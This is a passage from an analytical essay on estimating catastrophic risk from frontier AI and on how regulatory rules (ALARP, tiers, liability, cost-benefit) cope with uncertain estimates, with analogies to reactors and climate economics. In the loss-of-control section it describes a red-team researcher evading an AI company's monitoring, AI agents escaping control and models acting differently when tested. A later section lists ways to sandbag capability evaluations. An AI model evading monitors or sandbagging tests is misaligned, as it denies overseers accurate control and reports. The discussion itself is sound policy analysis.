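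By then AI had passed the virology milestone that the earlier panel associated with a 1.5 percent risk, yet the new panel's median was back at 0.3 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the two panels had different members and somewhat different definitions of an outbreak, but it suggests that forecasters may change their minds less when an AI ability arrives than when someone asks them to imagine it.

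Learning the results had a modest effect. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Their estimates also moved much closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, and people can agree more without becoming more accurate. They thought the risk would roughly double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI.

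The medians of 0.1 to 0.3 percent do not come from fully independent studies, so they confirm one another less than they might seem to. Righetti worked on the first survey, the chain and the laboratory trial, and he recruited his superforecasters based on their answers to the first survey.

### Cyberattacks

SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded the companies' safety frameworks, published nine models of AI-aided cyberattack at the end of 2025. Each model breaks an attack by one kind of attacker on one kind of target into steps from a standard catalogue. SaferAI estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. It tied these estimates to an AI's scores on two tests of hacking skill, so a better score would produce a higher estimate of risk.

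Human experts supplied some of the estimates and revised them after seeing other people's answers. The researchers also asked AI models to act as experts. They then combined the estimates in a computer simulation that drew a random value for each link, multiplied the values together, and repeated this thousands of times. They found that AI generally helps attackers, sometimes by making attacks more likely to work and sometimes by letting an attacker reach more targets.

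The simulated experts are the weakest part of this method. An AI model has learned from much the same reports that human experts have read, so agreement among fifty simulated experts wouldn't count as fifty independent opinions. Because cybercrime happens every day, police, security companies and insurers can count ordinary attacks and check whether a model's starting estimate is roughly right, which nobody can do for engineered epidemics. That check is less useful for an attack that disables a country's power grid, because few such attacks have happened.

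### Loss of control

A chain of estimates for loss of control starts with whether a model might pursue goals that its developer didn't intend, rather than with the number of attackers. The analyst then asks whether the model could hide those goals and whether the developer's monitoring would stop it in time. Analysts have no population of past cases from which to estimate any of these.

Anthropic expresses its risk estimates in words. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, recorded the company's view that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the question into many smaller claims. It rates hidden, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in most situations as "very unlikely". Four arguments based on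 earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models and direct tests of them support that rating. Anthropic considers two of these enough to make such misalignment "unlikely", and the other two "somewhat unlikely". The company thinks its other protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

Readers could turn those phrases into very different numbers. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 percent gets a 2 percent chance that a model has such goals and that the protections wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. Someone who reads them as 0.5 percent and 80 percent gets 0.1 percent, a twentieth as much. In both cases the chance of an actual catastrophe would be lower, since a misaligned model might never attempt one. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its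 ordinary sense, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, so a probability would have no exact event to apply to.

Verbal ratings show the direction of change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" between its first two reports. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that means the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

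Vague ratings may still be more honest than exact numbers. If Anthropic had written 0.04 percent, some readers would have assumed it had calculated the figure. But an outsider can't test whether a risk is "low", and can only judge whether the argument supports that rating. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its rating of "very low".

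Reviewers often have limited information too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a more direct approach, assessing the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating outside the companies' control. Its conclusion was also in words rather than numbers, that the agents could "plausibly" start a minimal operation of this kind. In a related test, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, according to a METR progress report (2026). But the monitors would have caught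 the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes planning the attack, as they might with an AI model. The test is useful evidence about one part of the risk, but it doesn't provide a percentage.

Specialists who give percentages disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Spread evenly over the years, these estimates are about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

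Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers. Those asked about AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment gave a median of 5 percent. Others, asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The second median should have been no higher than the first, because the second question covers fewer routes to disaster. Such inconsistent answers can show that many researchers are worried, but they are a poor basis for a calculation.

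### How fast is AI speeding up research?

Several arguments about losing control of AI depend on the speed of AI research, which is easier to measure than the chance of losing control. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the normal pace. In its public August report, Anthropic described the effect of AI on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

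METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public report would have learned that the company was under the threshold, but not that it was very close to it.

METR also made its own estimate after its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of AI tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called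 that guess substantially uncertain.

A range from 1.1 to 2.9 is very narrow compared with Righetti's ranges for epidemics, but the threshold of 2 falls in the middle of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of this project, read the published assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR, in its own review, called this only "plausible".

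Other people can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, even for people who could read it.

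Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. One reason is that models now score close to the maximum on some of Anthropic's best tests, so these tests can no longer show how much better one model is than another.

Measuring research speed perfectly would still leave most of the risk estimate undone, because nobody has worked out how much a doubling of that speed adds to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. METR and Anthropic could disagree about the threshold and still agree that the risk is low.

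### What the incidents of 2026 add

Much of the discussion of AI agents escaping control was hypothetical until the July attack on Hugging Face. Any estimate that treated such an escape as almost impossible now needs revising. Anthropic also discovered that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had contained a gap for eleven months, so estimates of how often safeguards work should include the possibility that one isn't fully working and nobody has noticed.

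These events are hard to turn into a rate. California's complaint against OpenAI includes 80 or more losses of control, but an analyst who counted only those the company had disclosed would get 27. A rate also requires the number of opportunities for failure, because eighty failures would be alarming in a thousand tests but would show very high reliability in a billion. An analyst could also count the July attack as one event or as 700, one for each agent involved.

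Even a perfect count gives an imprecise estimate of the rate when the number of events is small. If one serious attack happens in a year, the true rate could be anything from one every 40 years to five or six a year, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. There have been no catastrophes on the scale of the reference case. Four years without one, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared, would rule out only rates above about three every four years. Showing by counting alone that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The models would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace them every few months.

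### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the early 1970s, when commercial reactors were too new to have had many accidents. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, published the first full estimate of American reactor risk in 1975. The team traced each possible failure, such as a burst pipe, forward through the events that might follow, and traced failures of safety systems back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause them. Multiplying the probabilities gave about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year that a reactor's core would melt.

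In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method of Rasmussen's reactor safety study but couldn't say whether its probability estimates were too high or too low. The group was confident that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the margins of error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted.

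By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied about 0.7 accidents in which a core melted. Three major ones had occurred, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, about four times as many as predicted. The comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, whose team had studied two American designs quite unlike the one at Chernobyl. Fukushima is harder to discount, because a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, and an analysis of one reactor at a time can easily miss such a shared cause.

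Three accidents are a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 23,000 a year. The original estimate of 1 in 20,000 falls just inside that range, so even decades of worldwide operation did not provide quite enough data to rule it out.

Rasmussen's study was useful despite its errors. Its overall probability was unreliable, but it drew attention to small leaks and operator mistakes, which turned out to be central to the accident at Three Mile Island. Similarly, Righetti's ratios may be more reliable than his totals.

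Estimates for the Space Shuttle were much worse. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any given flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100. Managers said about 1 in 100,000, which would mean an average of one loss in almost 300 years of daily launches. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

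The engineers' estimate looks more accurate, but even it may have been too optimistic about the early flights. NASA's analysts later put the risk for those flights at around 1 in 10, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme as engineers found and fixed faults. The early shuttle also resembles frontier AI in that both groups had the same machine and test results, yet their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

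### Worse, or merely younger?

Some weaknesses in AI risk estimates arise because the field is new. The first reactor study also overstated its precision, and nuclear analysts improved their methods over the following decades by collecting data on failed parts, studying near misses and criticising one another's work. AI researchers have begun to do the same. Forecasters were wrong about the laboratory trial, but they had written down their predictions and could learn from the error. More trials and better incident reporting would probably narrow the ranges of estimates for biological and hacking risks.

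Other weaknesses won't disappear with practice. Terrorists and criminals adapt to whatever safeguards they meet, unlike a mechanical part such as a valve. Righetti found the evidence weakest on how many people would want to cause an epidemic, and better tests of AI models can't measure that. Reactors of one design run for decades, so data from a reactor will still apply to it years later, but an AI model may be obsolete before anyone has finished a trial of it. Ziosi and colleagues blame this pace of change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk.

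The risk of loss of control is also hard to estimate because a model may recognise tests more often than its developers realise, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, passing more tests wouldn't improve the estimate much.

For biology and cyberattacks, then, the estimates seem to be mainly young, with one or two links that will stay uncertain. Those for loss of control are worse in kind, because researchers don't yet agree on what the links are. The risks can be put in a rough order, from the easiest to estimate to the hardest:

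| Kind of risk | Why it has this place |
|---|---|
| Everyday AI-aided crime, such as fraud and ransomware | It happens often enough to count, and victims' losses provide a check |
| A cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Testers can rehearse many of the steps, but there are few large attacks to learn from |
| An epidemic started by amateurs with a known virus | Trials can measure the effect of AI on skill, but the number of willing attackers is a guess |
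| New biological weapons made by skilled teams | Researchers still need to develop good trials of how much AI helps experts, and nobody knows how deadly a new agent would be |
| Loss of control | There are no past catastrophes, no agreed chain of steps, and models may behave differently in tests |

Estimates tend to be less precise for the risks that could do more harm. Loss of control, which in the worst case would kill everyone, is the hardest of these risks to estimate, and fraud, which rarely kills anyone, is the easiest.

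## What do large errors and extreme harms do to each rule?

To be realistic, the reference case needs a range around its estimate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose evaluators are 90 percent confident that the yearly chance of the catastrophe is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP's limit on safeguard spending could then be anywhere from £1 million to £100 million a year.

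An inspector can't enforce a range that wide and has to pick a figure within it. Picking the middle would understate expected deaths, because they depend on the average, which is higher than the middle, as with the forecasts of an epidemic.

### How far the average is above the middle

If a model's annual risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the midpoint, counting in multiples of ten, is 1 in 10,000. Among 1,000 such models, about 500 would have the higher risk and together cause a catastrophe every two years on average. The other 500 would cause one every 200 years. The average risk per model is about 1 in 2,000, five times the midpoint.

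Real uncertainty is usually more gradual than that. Statisticians call a bell curve on a logarithmic scale a lognormal distribution. Under it, an estimate is as likely to be four times too high as four times too low. The usual measure of a bell curve's width is the standard deviation, and 90 percent of the possibilities lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. In the reference case that distance is a factor of ten, so one standard deviation is a factor of about four, whose natural logarithm is 1.4. The average then follows from a standard formula:

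mean ÷ median = e^(1.4² ÷ 2) ≈ 2.7

The true risk has an even chance of exceeding the median, which is 1 in 10,000 here. The mean is 2.7 in 10,000, and using it instead of the median raises the ALARP limit from £10 million to £27 million.

The choice between the median and the mean also matters for the other rules. An insurer that charged the developer £2 million a year, the expected loss at the median, would charge too little, because the average expected loss is £5.3 million. Suppose five developers each report a median risk of 100 in a million to a regulator with a budget of 500 in a million. The medians sum to exactly 500, but the total expected risk is the sum of the means, which is about 1,330 in a million.

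Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 percent, and the essay stresses that the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3 percent. Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether to use a simple average or a geometric mean, which equals the median for a lognormal distribution. Bates is right that a mean can describe the likely situation badly. The model in the reference case has a 76 percent chance of being safer than its mean risk. But a regulator that approved many such models based on their median risks would see 2.7 times as many catastrophes as it expected.

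The mean has a practical drawback, which is that it depends heavily on how uncertain the evaluators are. The median is 1 in 10,000 in every row of this table:

| Possible error either way (90% range) | Mean risk a year | ALARP limit, using the mean | Chance that the risk is above 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.25 in 10,000 | £12.5 million | 5% |
| 10 times | 2.7 in 10,000 | £27 million | 22% |
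| 30 times | 8.5 in 10,000 | £85 million | 30% |
| 100 times | 50 in 10,000 | £500 million | 35% |

The limit could rise fortyfold just because evaluators became less certain, even if they found nothing alarming about the model. HSE's policy of counting uncertainty against the operator would also raise the limit, but few inspectors would want to defend a £500 million demand based almost entirely on ignorance.

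### Near a boundary and far from one

The last column of the table shows how the same errors affect a tier. If the higher tier begins at a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year, its threshold is about 0.8 standard deviations above the median. In a bell curve, 22 percent of the area lies beyond that point, so a regulator who puts the model in the lower tier is probably right.

However, a regulator who considers only which tier is more likely will ignore most of the expected harm. The 22 percent of possibilities in which the regulator is wrong are the dangerous ones, and they account for 73 percent of the expected deaths.

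When an estimate is far from a tier boundary, most errors don't change the tier. On the staircase described at the start, the tenfold range around the reference case fits exactly inside its tier, so the model has a 90 percent chance of being in the right tier. For the ALARP limit, by contrast, there is an even chance that the correct figure differs from £10 million by more than a factor of 2.6.

Model A was just below the staircase's lower step and Model B was just above it, so only B's developer would have to buy the £1 million package. If evaluators could be wrong by a factor of ten about each model, and their errors were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance that A was actually the more dangerous.

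Tiers therefore look better when they are wide and most models are well inside them. But frontier models keep getting more capable, so every developer will spend some time near each boundary, and competitors with similar models are likely to get there at about the same time.

A regulator could allow for error by requiring 95 percent confidence that a model is below the boundary. With a tenfold range of error, the best estimate would have to be below 3 in 100,000, a tenth of the boundary, and the reference case would move to the higher tier. Anthropic used the same reasoning, without numbers, for its May 2025 precaution. This margin protects against underestimating the risk, but small errors matter just as much around the new line of 3 in 100,000.

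Deciding where a tier begins also requires an estimate of risk, though the estimate is harder to see when the boundary is a capability. For example, a company that starts a tier at models that can significantly help people with basic training has judged that models just below that line are safe enough with ordinary protection.

Engineers in other industries make this judgement more openly by using Safety Integrity Levels, which Feakins and colleagues see as a possible counterpart to the AI companies' tiers. The engineers assess the risk, use it to set the level a system must reach, and then work out how much its protections must reduce the risk. Industry standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars, usually support these levels, whereas AI companies define their own. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about the method but think similar standards could help frontier AI.

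The main difference between tiers and a smooth rule is how often someone has to estimate the risk. A single estimate can set a tier's boundary, but an error in it misplaces the boundary for every model. Under a smooth rule, evaluators estimate each model's risk separately, so some of their errors may cancel out. An error in a shared assumption, such as the number of people who want to start an epidemic, would affect every model under either rule.

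### Decisions that need only a ratio

Some decisions don't require anyone to know the size of the risk. Suppose the developer in the reference case can choose from three safeguards, each of which removes a separate part of the original risk:

| Safeguard | Share of the risk removed | Yearly cost | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 10% | £250,000 | £25,000 |
| Better filter | 50% | £3 million | £60,000 |
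| Vetted customers only | 30% | £7.5 million | £250,000 |

The identity checks are the best value whether the total risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because changing the total changes the benefit of every safeguard in the same proportion. A developer with £3.25 million to spend should buy the checks and the filter, and can work this out without estimating the total risk.

The developer needs an estimate of the risk to decide how much to spend. With a disproportion factor of 10, removing one percentage point of the risk in the reference case is worth £200,000 a year, so ALARP would require the checks and the filter but not the vetting. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, a percentage point would be worth only £20,000, and the developer could refuse all three. If it were 1 in 1,000, a percentage point would be worth £2 million, and the developer would have to buy all three.

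Declaring a risk tolerable also requires an estimate of its absolute size. A developer may be able to show that its safeguards stop 99 attacks out of 100, but that doesn't show whether the remaining risk is below a limit of 1 in 1 million.

Even the ranking of safeguards can be wrong. A filter that stops amateurs but not experts removes a large share of the risk only if most of the danger comes from amateurs. Comparing a biology filter with protection against a model that sabotages its developer is harder still, because it requires the ratio of the two risks, and researchers don't yet agree on how to estimate the risk of sabotage. Rankings are most reliable when they compare safeguards against the same threat.

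More precise estimates aren't always worth paying for. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of finding flaws in X-ray images of welds: software, a human inspector who cost £350 an image, and a hybrid in which the inspector checked the software's most serious findings. For one type of flaw, the expected costs of the three methods were close, so further testing of the software was worth up to £5,107 for every 100 images. For sound welds, it was worth nothing, because the hybrid was expected to remain the cheapest whatever the tests found. They conclude that testing should be done where it could change a decision, which isn't always where the uncertainty is greatest.

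The same reasoning applies to the safeguard in the reference case. ALARP requires it at £500,000 a year even if the risk is at the bottom of the range, and lets the developer refuse it at £200 million even if the risk is at the top. A more precise risk estimate matters when the cost is between these figures. With ALARP's weighted benefits, learning the true risk would be worth nearly £14 million a year on average if the safeguard cost £27 million, but only about £19,000 if it cost £1 million.

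### When the catastrophe could kill everyone

Some researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction. At £2 million each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth £16,000 trillion. The benefit of a safeguard that halves the risk then depends on how likely extinction is:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Value of halving it, per year | ALARP limit with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £8 trillion | £80 trillion |
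| 1 in 10,000 | £800 billion | £8 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | £8 billion | £80 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | £0.8 billion | £8 billion |

The £80 trillion in the top row is roughly the yearly output of the world economy. At that level of risk, ALARP no longer limits spending, because no safeguard a company could afford would be disproportionate. In the bottom row the limit is large, but the richest developers could pay it. The two rows differ by a factor of 10,000, and nobody has the evidence to rule either out.

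Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this problem because whoever is responsible for the risk may accept what remains once reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate, but they don't offer a calculation.

If the severity were infinite, ALARP wouldn't help. Even a tiny reduction in the probability would have infinite value, so no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. A developer couldn't rank its safeguards either, since one that halved the risk and one that reduced it by a millionth would be equally valuable. It could comply only by adding every available safeguard or abandoning the model.

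ALARP can set a limit on extinction risk only because 8 billion deaths is a finite number, and the limit is strict. Suppose withholding a model counts as a safeguard and the model would earn £1 billion a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could justify releasing it only if the yearly chance of extinction were below about 1 in 160 million. That is stricter than the limit of 1 in 100 million that Stuart Russell proposed. The calculation leaves out the model's benefits to its users, which might justify a higher limit, and the people who would never be born, which would lower it.

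Feakins and colleagues may have meant the everyday form of ALARP, in which an inspector relies on good practice and judgement. That form avoids the infinity only because it involves no multiplication, and it doesn't settle how much effort an extinction risk deserves.

Extinction is also hard to handle under the other rules. On the British limit line, its tolerable frequency is once in 800 billion years, which no evaluator could demonstrate. Liability, by contrast, is too weak, because a developer can't lose more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue. Evaluators can still apply a tier, since a model that crosses the boundary needs the same package of safeguards whether it threatens thousands of people or everyone. This makes their job easier, but the package may be far too weak for the larger threat.

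### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have argued about a similar infinity in climate policy. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) starts from the fact that people have little experience of extreme outcomes. They must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and their estimate may be wrong. This extra uncertainty gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

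Weitzman combined fat tails with the common economic assumption that the value of an extra pound rises without limit as people get poorer. As outcomes get worse, that value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected benefit of preserving a little wealth for the worst futures is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

The infinity disappears if survival has a finite value, but the answer then depends on that value. Weitzman calculates that if survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, people should be willing to give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of the end of life. His formula measures well-being as 1,001 − 1/C, where C is consumption and today's level is 1. Well-being today is therefore 1,000, and a 0.5 percent chance of losing it all reduces its expected value to 995. Cutting consumption to a sixth also reduces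 well-being to 995 (1,001 − 6).

Rough estimates for individuals put the value of a life at about 100 times a year's consumption. Using that value, the formula implies that people should give up only a third of their consumption to avoid the same danger. Nobody knows which multiple is right for a whole civilisation.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) objects that the value of an extra pound to a starving person is very large but not infinite. If that value has a ceiling, fat tails no longer imply that society should spend nearly everything it has. Depending on the ceiling and other assumptions, a thin-tailed distribution can justify spending more than a fat-tailed one.

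Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay that amount however small the chance of a collision, which no real society would do. Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include any policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies. For instance, the case for a biology filter shouldn't include the risk that an AI system takes control by some other route.

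Weitzman had anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that a ceiling removes the infinity but leaves a very large number that depends on the ceiling chosen. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) later found that about half or more of the expected loss from climate change comes from outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less. Similarly, in the reference case, the top 5 percent of possible risk levels contribute about 40 percent of the expected deaths.

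The critics seem right that the infinity comes from an unrealistic assumption, but Weitzman also seems right that analysts can't safely ignore the tail. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) concludes that no universal rule determines when cost–benefit analysis should apply. For AI, the expected number of deaths can't be infinite, because no more than 8 billion people can die. But the result still depends mostly on the part of the distribution for which there are no data.

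### How much to spend on AI's existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones avoids recommending that people spend more than they have. He notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. But giving up each extra dollar for safety hurts more as people become poorer, so Jones looks for the level of spending at which the next dollar would do as much good whether it went to safety or consumption.

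In the main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be eliminated. Future generations count for nothing. The best level of spending depends strongly on the size of the risk:

| Chance of extinction at the end of the decade | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
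|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | nothing |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

With the values in the main example, the recommended spending under Jones's formula is zero if the risk for the decade is below about 0.24 percent. Specialists disagree about whether the risk is that low. The median AI expert's estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, spread evenly over time, comes to about 0.4 percent a decade, which would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP under the formula. The median superforecaster's estimate comes to about 0.05 percent a decade, which would justify no spending.

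The recommendation to spend nothing shouldn't be taken too literally, because Jones assumes that spending 1 percent of a year's GDP would remove only about 0.7 percent of the risk that can be eliminated. If some safeguards are cheap and effective, they could be worth buying even when the risk is well below the cut-off. A developer can learn something about their cost and effectiveness by testing them, which is easier than determining the probability of extinction.

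### Is a bad number better than none?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would object to putting any of these probabilities into a formula. They argue that there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the probabilities. That leaves personal judgement, and a quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave estimates at least 100 times higher than those of a quarter of the superforecasters.

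A good record on other questions doesn't show whose judgement of rare dangers to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without being found out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts may help companies, but think governments shouldn't use them to justify costly restrictions.

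Hickman (2024) replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who turns out to be right. This works for questions that are settled fairly soon, such as whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. It doesn't answer the objection about extinction, because nobody will ever be able to check a low estimate of that risk against enough cases.

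Collman, Rogero and Brewer, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that building superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, and they want companies to publish more numbers. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none had a process for producing probabilities. They consider it unreasonably confident for a company to list the dangers it has thought of and act as if the rest were negligible.

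Collman and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive AI, which the company left out of its commitments in 2025 because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. They say a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would have justified leaving it out, but poor understanding did not. They want each company to estimate its total risk, including a figure for dangers nobody has thought of, and to state how much risk it will accept and how it arrived at both numbers. They argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for a different response from a 0.2 percent chance.

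They expect honest estimates to make the companies look reckless, so they have their own reasons for wanting the estimates published. But their argument doesn't depend on the risk being high. A company that releases a model has already decided the danger is acceptable, and refusing to give a number only makes that decision harder to challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments restricting people based on a guess. A company can disclose the guess behind its own decision without anyone treating it as a measurement.

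Outsiders can also work out what level of risk would justify a company's decisions. Suppose a developer refuses a safeguard that costs £1 billion a year and would halve its models' chance of causing extinction. If each life is valued at £2 million and safety gets no extra weight, the refusal makes sense only if the chance of extinction without the safeguard is below 1 in 8 million a year. A regulator could ask the developer to defend that number without having its own estimate.

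## Which rule is harder to game, and can the two be combined?

Honest errors in a risk estimate can be too high or too low. When a developer has to pay more for every increase in its estimated risk, its errors are likely to be mostly underestimates. How much it gains from them depends on how the rule's requirements change with the estimate.

Tiers give a few developers a strong reason to understate their risk, while a smooth rule gives every developer a weaker one. On the staircase of fictional prices described at the start, Model B's developer owed a £1 million package because its estimate of 0.11 expected deaths a year was just over the line at 0.1. Lowering that estimate by a tenth would save it the whole £1 million. The developer in the reference case, at one expected death a year, would have to lower its estimate more than tenfold to save anything. On the curve, every reduction saves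 every developer something, but lowering the estimate by a tenth saves B's developer only £11,000 and the reference developer £100,000.

### Landing just below the line

Economists have found the same behaviour in taxpayers. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied income tax in Pakistan, where crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Someone who earned just over a threshold could take home less than someone who earned just under it. Taxpayers clustered just below the thresholds, leaving a gap just above them.

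Clustering also depends on who reports the number. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) found that some Americans' reported incomes clustered at the point where a tax credit for low earners first reached its maximum. All of the clustering came from the self-employed rather than from employees, whose employers report their wages to the government.

Outside auditors don't solve this problem if the companies they audit choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and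 had other people repeat some measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

An AI developer that runs its own tests, like a self-employed taxpayer, reports the figures that determine its own obligations. Companies that cheat on AI tests usually want their models to look more capable, and evaluators have learned to watch for that. When a capability threshold triggers safeguards, a developer may instead want its model to look less capable, which is easier to fake. It can stop testing early, use weak prompts, or train the model to do badly on a particular test.

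A model may also fall just below a tier's threshold for good reasons. If a developer removes dangerous biology from its training data to avoid a higher tier, the model is safer, which is what the tier is meant to achieve. Tax researchers can spot suspicious clusters near a threshold because they have a great many tax returns to examine. A regulator with a few dozen frontier models would see no such pattern and would have to investigate each model near the threshold.

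### What banks did with their own risk models

Bank regulation is the closest real test of a rule whose requirements scale with a company's own risk estimates. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the first international agreement, reached in Basel in 1988, a bank needed £8 million of capital for a £100 million company loan, however risky the borrower was. Under the second, banks could either keep to a traditional approach that didn't use their own models or estimate each borrower's probability of default, which a formula converted into a capital requirement.

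The formula gives banks a reason to underestimate the chance of default. With standard assumptions for the other inputs, a £100 million loan to a company with a 2 percent yearly chance of default requires about £9.2 million of capital. If the bank puts the chance at 1 percent, it needs only £7.4 million.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied records of individual loans in Germany, which introduced the new rules in 2007. Banks that chose the model-based approach moved their loans to it in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two approaches in the same period and check the banks' predictions against later defaults.

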